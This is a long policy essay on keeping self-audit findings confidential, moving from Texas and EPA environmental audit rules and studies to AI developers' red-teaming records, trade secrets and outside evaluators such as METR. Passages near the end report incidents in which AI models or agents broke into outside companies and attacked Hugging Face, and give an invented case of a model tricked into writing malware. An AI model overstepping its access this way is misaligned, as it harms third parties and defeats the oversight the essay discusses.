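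Texas law generally makes an agency's completed reports public unless another law makes them confidential. The Texas Attorney General (2017) applied that rule to TCEQ's files in a ruling on requests for records about a plant owned by the chemical company Arkema. One requester had asked for all air, soil and water monitoring results. The Samsung dispute concerns two attachments to a completed report, but the investigators' own findings reached the press within weeks.

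Mandatory reporting is another source. TCEQ's enforcement file on the spill also covers a wafer shredding unit that Samsung built and operated without the required air permit. Samsung disclosed this in a January 2021 deviation report, which the holder of a federal operating permit must file when it departs from the permit's terms. The violation had lasted 967 days and accounted for $14,100 of the $186,326 penalty in the proposed settlement. An audit privilege could not have kept the report confidential, because the law required Samsung to file it.

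The file even contains traces of audits that Samsung kept private. It lists notices from July 2019 and October 2022 in which Samsung told TCEQ that it planned an audit. Beside each one, TCEQ recorded that no disclosure of violation was associated with it. The file does not show whether the auditors found anything.

Neither notice covers the work that Arcadis began in January 2022. Samsung can still claim the privilege, which, unlike immunity, does not require notice in Texas. But Samsung had no earlier letter to show that it regarded the work as an audit at the time. A company that skips the notice therefore has less evidence if someone later disputes the privilege.

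If one of the planned audits had found a violation and Samsung had sought immunity, a reporter could also have requested the company's disclosure of violation. But the auditors' explanation of why the violation happened could have stayed in the privileged report.

### When the EPA releases disclosures

At the federal level, a requester was once much less likely to get a company's disclosure while the case was open. The EPA has always considered disclosures under its Audit Policy releasable after it resolves them. But in a 1997 memo, Steven Herman, then the agency's head of enforcement, told staff to generally withhold records of unresolved ones. He relied on Exemption 7(A) of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers law enforcement records whose release could interfere with a proceeding.

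The EPA's *Notice of eDisclosure Portal Launch* (2015) reversed that presumption. Staff would now decide case by case, favouring release unless they could reasonably foresee that it would harm an interest protected by an exemption. The EPA expected to release most disclosures relatively soon after receiving them, because it planned to check them for serious problems within a few months. It might withhold one for longer if the company needed extra time to correct a violation.

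The change mattered more because the EPA introduced its online disclosure system at the same time. The system automatically resolves Category 1 disclosures, which mainly concern late or missing chemical reports and meet all the policy's conditions. Almost all other disclosures fall into Category 2, and the EPA reviews these for a lower penalty only if it later considers enforcement. Many of them might therefore never be resolved, and under the 1997 approach they could have stayed secret indefinitely.

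Suppose a factory discovers that it may have discharged wastewater without a permit. A member of the public could request the factory's first online report, which it may have to file before it has finished checking the facts, and its later certification that it has corrected the violation. If the factory decides that no violation occurred and withdraws its disclosure, the EPA still keeps a record of the withdrawn disclosure, and people can request that too.

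These records usually give less detail than an audit report. In one notice, the EPA tells companies to leave confidential business information out of the online system and submit it separately if the agency needs it, and repeats its promise not to ask routinely for audit reports. A requester might therefore learn that the factory had an unpermitted discharge and corrected it, but not that its engineers had warned about the problem for years.

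The EPA recognised that publicity could discourage companies from reporting their violations. Private groups can sue under several federal environmental laws, and public disclosures could help them find companies to sue. The agency thought the risk of a lawsuit was small for companies whose violations were entirely in the past, and it was optimistic that they would keep reporting, but it gave no figures to support this. The risk is greater for a company that is still correcting a violation, although that is also when neighbours may find the information most useful.

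It is unclear whether the EPA still applies the 2015 presumption. The notice describes the approach as guidance that the agency can revise without telling the public. Even if the EPA returned to the 1997 memo, it could no longer withhold unresolved disclosures automatically, because FOIA's own foreseeable-harm requirement would still apply. A requester could therefore challenge a blanket refusal in court.

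### Data that companies cannot keep confidential

A company that gives test results to the EPA may also try to protect them as confidential business information. Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA protect trade secrets it obtains from companies, but not "emission data". Under EPA regulations, emission data includes the information needed to determine what a source has released into the air, how much, how often and at what concentration. It can also include how fast the plant was operating, if that is needed to calculate how much it was allowed to emit.

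The rule can apply to voluntary submissions, because the regulations cover information that the EPA could have demanded under section 114, even if it never did. If a Texas refinery gave the EPA the results of a voluntary stack test, for example, the pollutant readings would be public. The refinery could still protect details of its production process that weren't needed to work out the emissions. The Clean Water Act has a similar rule for effluent data, which describes the pollutants a facility discharges into water.

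Under the air rule, information about equipment used only for research and products not yet on the market counts as emission data only to the extent that the EPA needs to release it to show whether a source is complying with the law. A company can therefore keep more of its early testing confidential. If lawmakers copied this distinction for AI, the disclosure rule could leave out the period when a developer is already using a powerful model internally but has not released it.

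The Toxic Substances Control Act similarly limits what chemical companies can keep confidential. It defines a health and safety study as any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, including the underlying data. The definition covers research on workers' exposure as well as laboratory toxicity tests. The EPA can release such a study, even if the company calls it confidential, when the chemical is on the market or when the act requires testing or advance notice for it. The company can still protect parts that would reveal how it makes the chemical or the proportions of ingredients in a mixture.

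The same law can also require a company to report the results of a voluntary study. Under section 8(e), a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the EPA if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk of injury. The duty does not apply if the company knows that the EPA already has adequate information. A manufacturer can choose whether to commission an extra toxicity test, but if the test reveals a serious new danger, it must report the finding and usually cannot keep it confidential.

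## Does protection lead companies to test more?

A chemical manufacturer has a reason not to run a safety test if it must report a dangerous result and usually cannot keep that result confidential. Supporters of audit privilege make the same argument about self-audits. Since the late 1990s, researchers have checked this claim by comparing what companies did in states with and without audit laws.

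### The incentive as a formula

Suppose a test costs a company *c* and finds a problem with probability *q*. Repairing the problem early saves *s* compared with dealing with it later. But the test also leaves a record. If it shows a problem, there is a probability *r* that the record will cause the company a loss *L*, such as a fine, a lawsuit or lost business. The company tests if

*qs* > *c* + *qrL*

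In an invented example, a test costs $50,000 and has a 0.2 chance of finding a problem. Repairing the problem early saves $1 million, but the record of it leads to a $2 million loss with probability *r*. The expected saving is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, which leaves $150,000 after paying for the test. The expected loss from the record is 0.2 × *r* × $2 million, or $400,000 × *r*. The company therefore tests only if *r* is below 0.375.

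A privilege lowers *r* because litigants can no longer demand the record. If *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, this company starts testing. If an agency then obtains a copy, and a reporter is likely to get it through a records request, *r* may rise back to 0.5, and the company stops testing.

Immunity lowers *L* instead. If fines make up $800,000 of the $2 million loss, immunity reduces *L* to $1.2 million, and the company tests while *r* is below 0.625. However, the company gets immunity only by reporting the violation, which in Texas it does in a public letter. If reporting made the remaining loss certain, the expected loss would be $240,000, and the company would not test.

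For many companies, protection does not affect the decision to test. With the original numbers, a company that stood to lose less than $750,000 would test even if it knew the record would become public, while a company whose test cost more than $200,000 would not run it even in complete secrecy.

### What the formula omits

The formula includes only the company's own gains and losses. Suppose the problem is a leak that would do $5 million of damage to neighbours, who would never trace it to the company. The test would then cost $50,000 and save the company and its neighbours $1.2 million on average, yet at *r* = 0.5 the company would still refuse to run it. This is a good argument for privilege, but part of *L* may be compensation that the neighbours could win by using the record. If privilege saves the company this money, the neighbours bear the damage themselves, and they may keep using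 a polluted stream because no one has told them it is polluted.

The formula also assumes that *q* is fixed and that the company repairs whatever it finds. In practice a company can choose tests that are unlikely to find much, or write its report so vaguely that the record does the company no harm, and then more tests would not mean more repairs.

Another omission is a company's effort to prevent problems. *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) models a company that can prevent violations, audit and report them, or do neither. In another invented example, prevention costs $60,000. Without it, there is a 50 percent chance of a violation and a 50 percent chance that inspectors catch any violation, which would cost the company $400,000. The expected cost of doing nothing is $100,000, so the company pays for prevention. The regulator then cuts the cost of a self-reported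 violation to $50,000, including the repair. An audit costs $20,000, so auditing and reporting costs $45,000 on average. This is less than the cost of prevention, so the company audits instead of preventing violations, and violations become more likely.

In Stafford's model, the lower penalty can still help the environment because some companies that would never have paid for prevention start finding and fixing their violations. Whether this gain outweighs the loss depends on how many companies of each kind there are.

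### Did the laws produce more audits?

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which provides research and training to state lawmakers, published an evaluation of the audit laws in 1998. Interviewers questioned environmental managers at 988 manufacturing facilities in more than 30 states. All the facilities had major environmental permits and reported their toxic releases to the EPA. The EPA paid for the study but did not design the questions or write the report, according to Stoner and Miller, who give these results:

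| | States with an audit law | States with only an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Facilities that had audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing facilities that gave fear of agencies using the report as a very important reason | 47% | 36% | 57% |

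The NCSL found no statistically significant difference between the three groups of states in auditing or in its growth. Among facilities that knew their state had an audit law, 62 percent said the law had made no difference to their audit programme, and 27 percent said it had made a minor difference. About 90 percent of facilities said they audited to measure their compliance and to correct violations before inspectors found them.

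The figures on fear come from only about 200 facilities, divided among three groups, so the differences between groups may be due to chance. Still, managers at nearly half the non-auditing facilities in states with an audit law said they worried that agencies would use their reports. The formula uses the company's own estimate of *r*, and these managers apparently did not think the law had lowered it enough.

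Only 41 percent of the facilities responded to the survey, and those with audit programmes may have been more willing to do so. Since about four in five already audited, a law could not have raised the number much. The NCSL put privilege and immunity laws in one category, so its results cannot separate their effects. The NCSL also asked state agencies about auditing, but most did not know how many companies did it.

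Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, reached a similar result by another method. They studied Clean Air Act compliance at facilities owned by a sample of S&P 500 companies. They modelled auditing and compliance together, because companies that audit may differ from others in ways that also affect compliance. Neither privilege nor immunity had a statistically significant effect on auditing. Facilities were more likely to audit if their parent company had been inspected before, was large and visible, or faced a greater risk of liability for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.

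Together, these studies suggest that large manufacturers would audit even without an audit law. Smaller firms, with fewer lawyers and less experience of inspections, might respond differently.

### Separating privilege from immunity

Companies do not have to tell the EPA about their audits, so Stafford had no data on them and looked instead at whether inspectors found violations at about 9,500 large hazardous-waste facilities between 1992 and 2001. She adjusted for the fact that inspectors can only catch violations at facilities they visit. For a typical facility covered by the EPA's Audit Policy, she estimated an 18 percent chance of a detected violation in a given year. The chance fell to 15 percent with a state privilege, and to 16 percent with both privilege and immunity. A state law or policy that offered lower penalties for self-reported violations, usually without requiring an audit,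 reduced it by another four points.

Stafford suggests that companies with a privilege audit more and correct problems before they become violations. But a privilege could also reduce the number of detected violations by making violations harder for inspectors to find.

*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) avoids that difficulty by comparing the toxic air emissions of 93 industries across the fifty states from 1989 to 2003, with 22,408 observations. The estimates account for lasting differences between states and industries and for national trends. In the main models, privilege reduced emissions by 8 to 16 percent, while complete immunity increased them by 4.5 to 12 percent. Government inspections fell by 5 to 15 percent with privilege and rose by 7 to 17 percent with immunity.

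They argue that privilege encourages companies to audit while leaving most penalties in place, whereas complete immunity removes so much of the penalty that companies take less care. Adding the two effects together, a state with both privilege and immunity would have had emissions about 4 percent lower than a state with neither. Laws that only reduced penalties, and only for small businesses, lowered emissions by about 9 to 11 percent. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again concludes that privilege tends to reduce pollution by encouraging audits.

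Khanna and Widyawati found nearly the opposite. In their sample, privilege was associated with worse compliance with the Clean Air Act, and immunity had no significant effect. Their result on auditing also makes the other findings harder to explain, because it is unclear how privilege could have reduced emissions by as much as 16 percent if it does not lead companies to audit more. Companies might have made their audits more thorough without running more of them, but none of these researchers measured thoroughness.

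The findings may disagree partly because few states have one protection without the other. Guerrero and Innes count 20 states with both protections, four with only a privilege and two with only immunity. An unrelated change in one or two of those six states could distort the estimates. States also chose their own laws, and a state that passed a privilege may have been changing its environmental enforcement in other ways at the same time.

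### Which companies report their violations?

A company can also audit, repair what it finds and tell no one. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, includes this option in a later model. In that model, when audits and pollution control are both cheap, the company does best to do both and disclose nothing, because it has little to fear from an inspection. A law could therefore increase audits without increasing disclosures, or the reverse.

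Stafford used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the EPA's list of companies that had reported violations in 2001. The list contained 431 disclosures covering at least 1,158 facilities. She matched 325 of them to a database of about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected the following year, especially if they had a poor compliance record. Facilities that inspectors visited often were more likely to disclose.

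State immunity laws also had a statistically significant effect on disclosure, and according to Guerrero and Innes, an earlier draft of her study found that state policies had generally positive effects. This fits the incentives, since immunity, unlike privilege, depends on reporting. The NCSL, however, found almost identical disclosure rates in all three groups of states.

The prospect of fewer inspections can also encourage companies to disclose violations strategically. Stafford cites a study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that more than 90 percent of the violations disclosed to the EPA between 1994 and 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping. They suggested that companies might be disclosing minor violations as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away from worse ones.

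In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether disclosure reliably shows that a company is policing itself. In the later version, they report that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed violations. Companies that also committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter enforcement was justified.

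Auditing alone may achieve less. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, studied manufacturers in Michigan and found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance or on the chance of an inspection. This may be because a company that audits privately, unlike one that discloses a violation, has made no commitment to the regulator. Evans, Liu and Stafford also found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit, although audits there would probably have uncovered more violations.

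Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead companies to disclose violations. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the EPA's Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use it but had been caught violating environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. But inspectors had probably visited many of the companies in the second group, since inspections are a common way for violators to get caught, and this could have hidden an effect.

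The EPA had more success when it warned a small group of companies directly. In 1996, its Midwest office wrote to 22 small steel mills, offering lower penalties for violations they reported and announcing that it would inspect mills the following year. Stoner and Miller report that 12 of the 22 disclosed violations. The office had no comparison group, and it also gave the mills compliance advice, so the threat of inspection may not explain the whole response.

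### Disclosures after the EPA's 2015 change

In 2015 the EPA began to favour releasing companies' disclosures to the public even before it had resolved them. If publicity deters companies from disclosing, disclosures should have fallen afterwards, other things being equal.

The published totals allow only a rough comparison. Kirkland, in *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*, reports that companies had made more than 2,000 disclosures through the EPA's online system since its launch in 2015. That is about 300 to 400 a year, depending on whether the total runs to the end of 2020 or to mid-2022, compared with Stafford's 431 for 2001. But the later figure leaves out disclosures by new owners, who do not use the online system, and a single disclosure can cover many facilities. A proper comparison would need annual counts from just before and after the change, sorted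 by kind of violation.

Even a sharp rise or fall in those counts would not show the effect of publicity, because the EPA changed several things at once. The new online system automatically granted relief for some paperwork violations, which could have increased disclosures, but it gave no prompt decision on most other violations, which could have reduced them. Companies might also have disclosed less for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as expecting fewer inspections or having fewer violations to report.

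The total could also stay steady if companies stopped disclosing illegal discharges but reported more late forms, and the public would then learn less about pollution. A company that stopped disclosing might still be auditing and fixing problems in private. Researchers could learn more by comparing what the same companies disclosed to the EPA with what they disclosed to a state whose release rules had not changed.

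The EPA was poorly placed to answer the question itself. Its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, reported in June 2022 that the EPA had no performance measures for the online system and did not systematically use its data to study the effects of the Audit Policy.

The inspector general also examined how staff screened disclosures that the system does not resolve automatically, which the EPA says it checks for signs of crime or imminent danger. According to Kirkland, the agency had no written national guidance or training for this screening. Most regional offices did it inconsistently or not at all, and some staff did not know whose job it was. The EPA agreed to provide training by September 2022, and to write guidance and start measuring the system's results by September 2023.

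If an office does not screen the disclosures it receives, a company could report a serious hazard without any official acting on it. A reporter or neighbour who requested the disclosure might then be the first person outside the company to read it closely. Publicity may discourage some companies from reporting, but it can also make the reports still filed more useful.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

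There may be no comparable study of AI developers, and one would be hard to do. Guerrero and Innes could compare dozens of industries across fifty states, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Researchers also have no equivalent of the toxic release figures to check whether a developer that tested more had a safer model.

The incentives also differ. Manufacturers audited largely to find violations before an inspector did, whereas AI developers face no long-established system of routine inspections. But *s* may be very large for a developer, since a dangerous weakness found after release could force it to withdraw a product that millions of people use. Such a company would run many tests even without legal protection. A privilege might have more effect on which additional tests it ran and how frankly its staff described the results, but the environmental studies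 did not measure either.

The environmental evidence gives more reason to be wary of complete immunity than of privilege. Stafford found worse results when states added immunity, as did Guerrero and Innes, and Khanna and Widyawati found no benefit from it. The Michigan study also suggests a problem for any voluntary scheme. If AI developers behave like the manufacturers in that study, the ones with the weakest safety records will be the least likely to run extra tests.

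## Should AI developers' internal evaluations be confidential?

Like the manufacturers that worried about self-audits, AI developers fear that someone may use their written findings against them in court. They also say that details of their tests could help competitors or help people misuse the models.

### Why developers want to keep results private

*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, describes the legal risk of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to see what harmful things they can make it do. Thorough testers create many records, including their messages to one another, the steps they took and their conclusions. In a later lawsuit, the other side could use these records to argue that the developer knew about a flaw. The records are most damaging if the developer cannot show that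 it acted on them.

Suppose testers discover in March that a certain kind of prompt gets a model to write working malware. The developer releases the model in April with a partial fix, and in June criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues, the test record would let it show that the developer foresaw the attack, rather than argue only that it should have. That may also support a claim for punitive damages.

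A developer that keeps no record also takes a risk, because the hospital could blame it for failing to test. And a developer that found and fixed a flaw would probably want to show the court its records. The fear of lawsuits therefore applies mainly to flaws that the developer knew about and accepted. Such flaws are common in AI, because developers can usually make a model harder to misuse but cannot make misuse impossible.

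Disclosure could also help competitors. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, imagines a developer that invents a highly efficient way to test models, which any competitor could copy after learning its basic premise. A developer may even have reason to hide that it has achieved a particular ability. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that bears on the company's safety work.

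Anthropic adds that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors. This could include complete logs of successful attacks and lists of weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. Publication can also spoil a test, because later models may learn the answers from their training data.

To prevent misuse, a developer needs to withhold the prompts that broke its model, but it can usually disclose that testers broke it. A developer that fears a lawsuit wants to hide the fact that testers succeeded.

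### What lawyers can protect today

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to get or give legal advice. If a developer claimed the privilege for a red-teaming report, a judge would ask why the developer ran the test, because most courts protect a communication only if its main purpose was legal advice.

Some AI tests meet this standard. For example, a lawyer might direct a test of whether a hiring model discriminates, or whether a model reproduces copyrighted text, to advise the company on a particular law. Eichen and colleagues think the privilege would probably cover such work. They wrote when President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force and no court had ruled on the question.

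One suggestion is that AI developers follow the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after hackers stole its customers' data. One was for business purposes, and outside lawyers directed the other so that they could give Target legal advice. A court held that the second was privileged because Target had kept the two apart. An AI developer could separate its legal tests from its other tests by using a different team for them, having outside lawyers hire that team, and stating the legal purpose in the contract.

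The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an opponent can still obtain factual material in these documents by showing that it substantially needs the material and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. The doctrine suits a test that lawyers order after an injured user threatens to sue. It is harder to apply to pre-release tests, which the developer would run anyway and which take place before any dispute. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though outside lawyers oversaw the work, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons.

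Most internal evaluations inform ordinary product decisions. Engineers test successive versions of a model to see whether training has given it a dangerous ability, whether a new filter works and whether the company can release the model. Copying a lawyer into their emails does not turn these decisions into legal advice. According to Eichen and colleagues, routinely involving lawyers in tests with no concrete legal purpose may even weaken the company's claim to confidentiality.

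The steps that preserve the privilege can also hinder safety work. Eichen and colleagues advise developers to show the results to as few employees as possible, chiefly those who deal with the legal risk, but the engineers who build the next model may also need to know how the previous one failed.

They also advise telling regulators and the public as little as possible, because disclosing part of a privileged report can waive the privilege for the rest. A judge would consider whether the company disclosed the material for tactical advantage, whether it released only the favourable parts and how much detail it gave. A developer that publishes a reassuring summary of its red teaming might therefore have to produce the rest of the report, including the less favourable findings. Sharing the full report with an independent evaluator carries a similar risk, unless the evaluator is working for the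 developer's lawyers.

As with environmental audits, even a successful claim of privilege would not protect the underlying facts. The hospital's lawyers could ask an engineer under oath what the model was able to do, even if the engineer knew it only from the privileged report.

A statute modelled on the Texas audit act could solve some of these problems. The Texas privilege does not depend on a lawyer, and it can survive disclosure to state officials. But the act protects six-month checks of legal compliance, whereas AI developers test continually and are mostly looking for dangers that no law covers. A privilege broad enough for this work would apply to most of what a developer knows about its product's safety.

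Hattingh describes a federal liability bill that would instead reward openness by giving developers a safe harbour, a form of immunity, only if they made a public disclosure. Developers could redact trade secrets only if the secrets were unrelated to the product's safety.

### What other people would lose

Under an audit privilege, the hospital could question the engineers but not read their report. Supporters would reply that the engineers might never have written the report without that protection, but the environmental studies offer only weak evidence for this.

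Supporters of confidentiality could also argue that injured people can gather their own evidence, since neighbours of a factory can sample the air and anyone can test a model that is on sale. But the developer may have changed the model since the harm occurred, or may never have released the version that caused it. The engineers' memories would then be a poor substitute for the logs they wrote at the time.

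A developer that controls the records also controls how the public hears about them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged this about his company's safety reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report and gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions' estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR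 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both versions were consistent with the same estimate, so a rule against false statements would not have helped. Readers of the public version could not tell how close Anthropic was to the line.

In other cases the developer itself does not know what happened. Fortune (2026) recounts that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Nobody noticed until months later, when Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Fortune's commentary warns that nothing guarantees the next incident will be disclosed. But the episode also supports the case for confidentiality, because a developer afraid to keep detailed logs might never have discovered the break-ins.

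Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra reasons that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI systems, so an outsider's verdict on a company's safety claims is worth little by itself.

She thinks publication would help developers learn from one another, since competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. It would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have less to gain from moving fast than the companies' employees do. And if evaluators had to show their evidence, others could tell which were competent and which were too friendly to the company.

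Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

### When safety information is also a trade secret

Trade secret law can cover much of what Cotra wants published. To qualify, information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret. Hattingh explains that trade secrets can include a model's design, its training data, the computing power used to train it and even knowledge of what does not work. Companies in other industries have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals and cigarette ingredients.

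Hattingh studied bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. All four would have required developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but allowed them to redact trade secrets. A developer could therefore obey the law while leaving out a fact that readers needed to judge the danger. It could also redact information that only arguably qualified as a trade secret, since probably no one would challenge the claim.

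The bills had some safeguards. Developers would have had to describe and justify their redactions as far as they could without revealing the secret. In every state except California, the attorney general could have asked for the full text. Illinois and Michigan would also have required a yearly outside audit. Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputes about trade secrets.

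Under his own proposal, developers could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, but they could still withhold it to protect public safety or national security. The law could separately exempt some valuable items, such as model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Developers would also send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side.

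Developers might reply that this would destroy valuable property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court applied that rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). The Court held that publishing the pesticide data Monsanto had given the EPA could amount to a taking if the company had submitted the data under a legal promise of secrecy, but not if it had submitted them after Congress withdrew that promise.

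Some courts have protected companies' secrets even without a promise of confidentiality. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish cigarette ingredients, partly because tobacco companies had long been allowed to keep them secret. Hattingh therefore wants states to limit AI trade secrets early, before developers can say they rely on secrecy. An audit privilege with no public-interest exception would encourage that reliance.

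His proposal would require an exemption in the state's public records law, which he does not discuss. The attorney general would hold unredacted plans, and the exemption would have to cover the parts that remained secret.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Amodei said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

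On October 13, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. One of these people said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once.

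Another person, who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators, said a more basic difficulty is that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) also relays Reuters's report that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, according to the two sources, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

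Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic kept a right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say publicly when it had made large cuts.

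Anthropic's terms for new evaluators fell short of Amodei's pledge because a right to approve a report, even a temporary one, is editorial control. OpenAI's practice is easier to reconcile with its promise. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI's statement of September 22 supported editorial autonomy but recognised the need to protect confidential information. Even so, a company can weaken a report without rewriting it if the company decides which details are secret.

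Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

### Reviewers who see what the public cannot

Anthropic's agreement with METR is a compromise between secrecy and publication. Qualified outsiders see confidential material, and the public gets their conclusions with as much evidence as the company will release. These reviewers can contradict the company in public. For example, METR (2026) read non-public material about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

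Readers also need to know what the reviewer had to leave out. In 2025 METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's choice of redactions. For the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and had published only summaries of the results. This time METR did not review whether it was appropriate to withhold the rest.

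METR later worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks of AI agents that the companies used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from gaps noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still had to take METR's word for this, but they knew where evidence was missing.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, made a similar statement after investigating the Hugging Face attack. Radar Digital reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. Readers cannot tell from a statement about redactions how the emphasis changed.

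A harder case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That question concerns both safety and the company's lead over its competitors. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

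METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public could still examine part of the reasoning. METR's main analysis found that benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also rested on the hidden evidence, so outsiders could not check how it had settled on a figure of about two. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

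According to Brinsa, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. This is partly a safety argument, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more for a given redaction.

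Despite the redactions, METR again disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had much more trouble reaching that view from the public report alone.

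Confidential review therefore gives the public more than an audit privilege would, if the reviewer is competent and willing to criticise the company. Developers currently have considerable influence over both. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Brinsa says that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for information. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but a company that can choose its evaluator can still avoid one that has criticised it before.

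Legislators could take some of these decisions away from developers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that, in the version Anthropic supported, would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI endorsed a version that did not go as far. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists auditing and evaluators with employee-like access among those principles.

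Such a law would also have to specify who keeps the confidential evidence. FOIA does not cover a private evaluator's files, so a reporter cannot use it to get the evidence that METR saw at Anthropic. If the law required evaluators to file their full reports with a federal agency, or had government staff do the reviews and keep copies, the reporter could request those records, and the agency would need an exemption to refuse.

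## Would federal FOIA release safety information that an AI developer volunteers?

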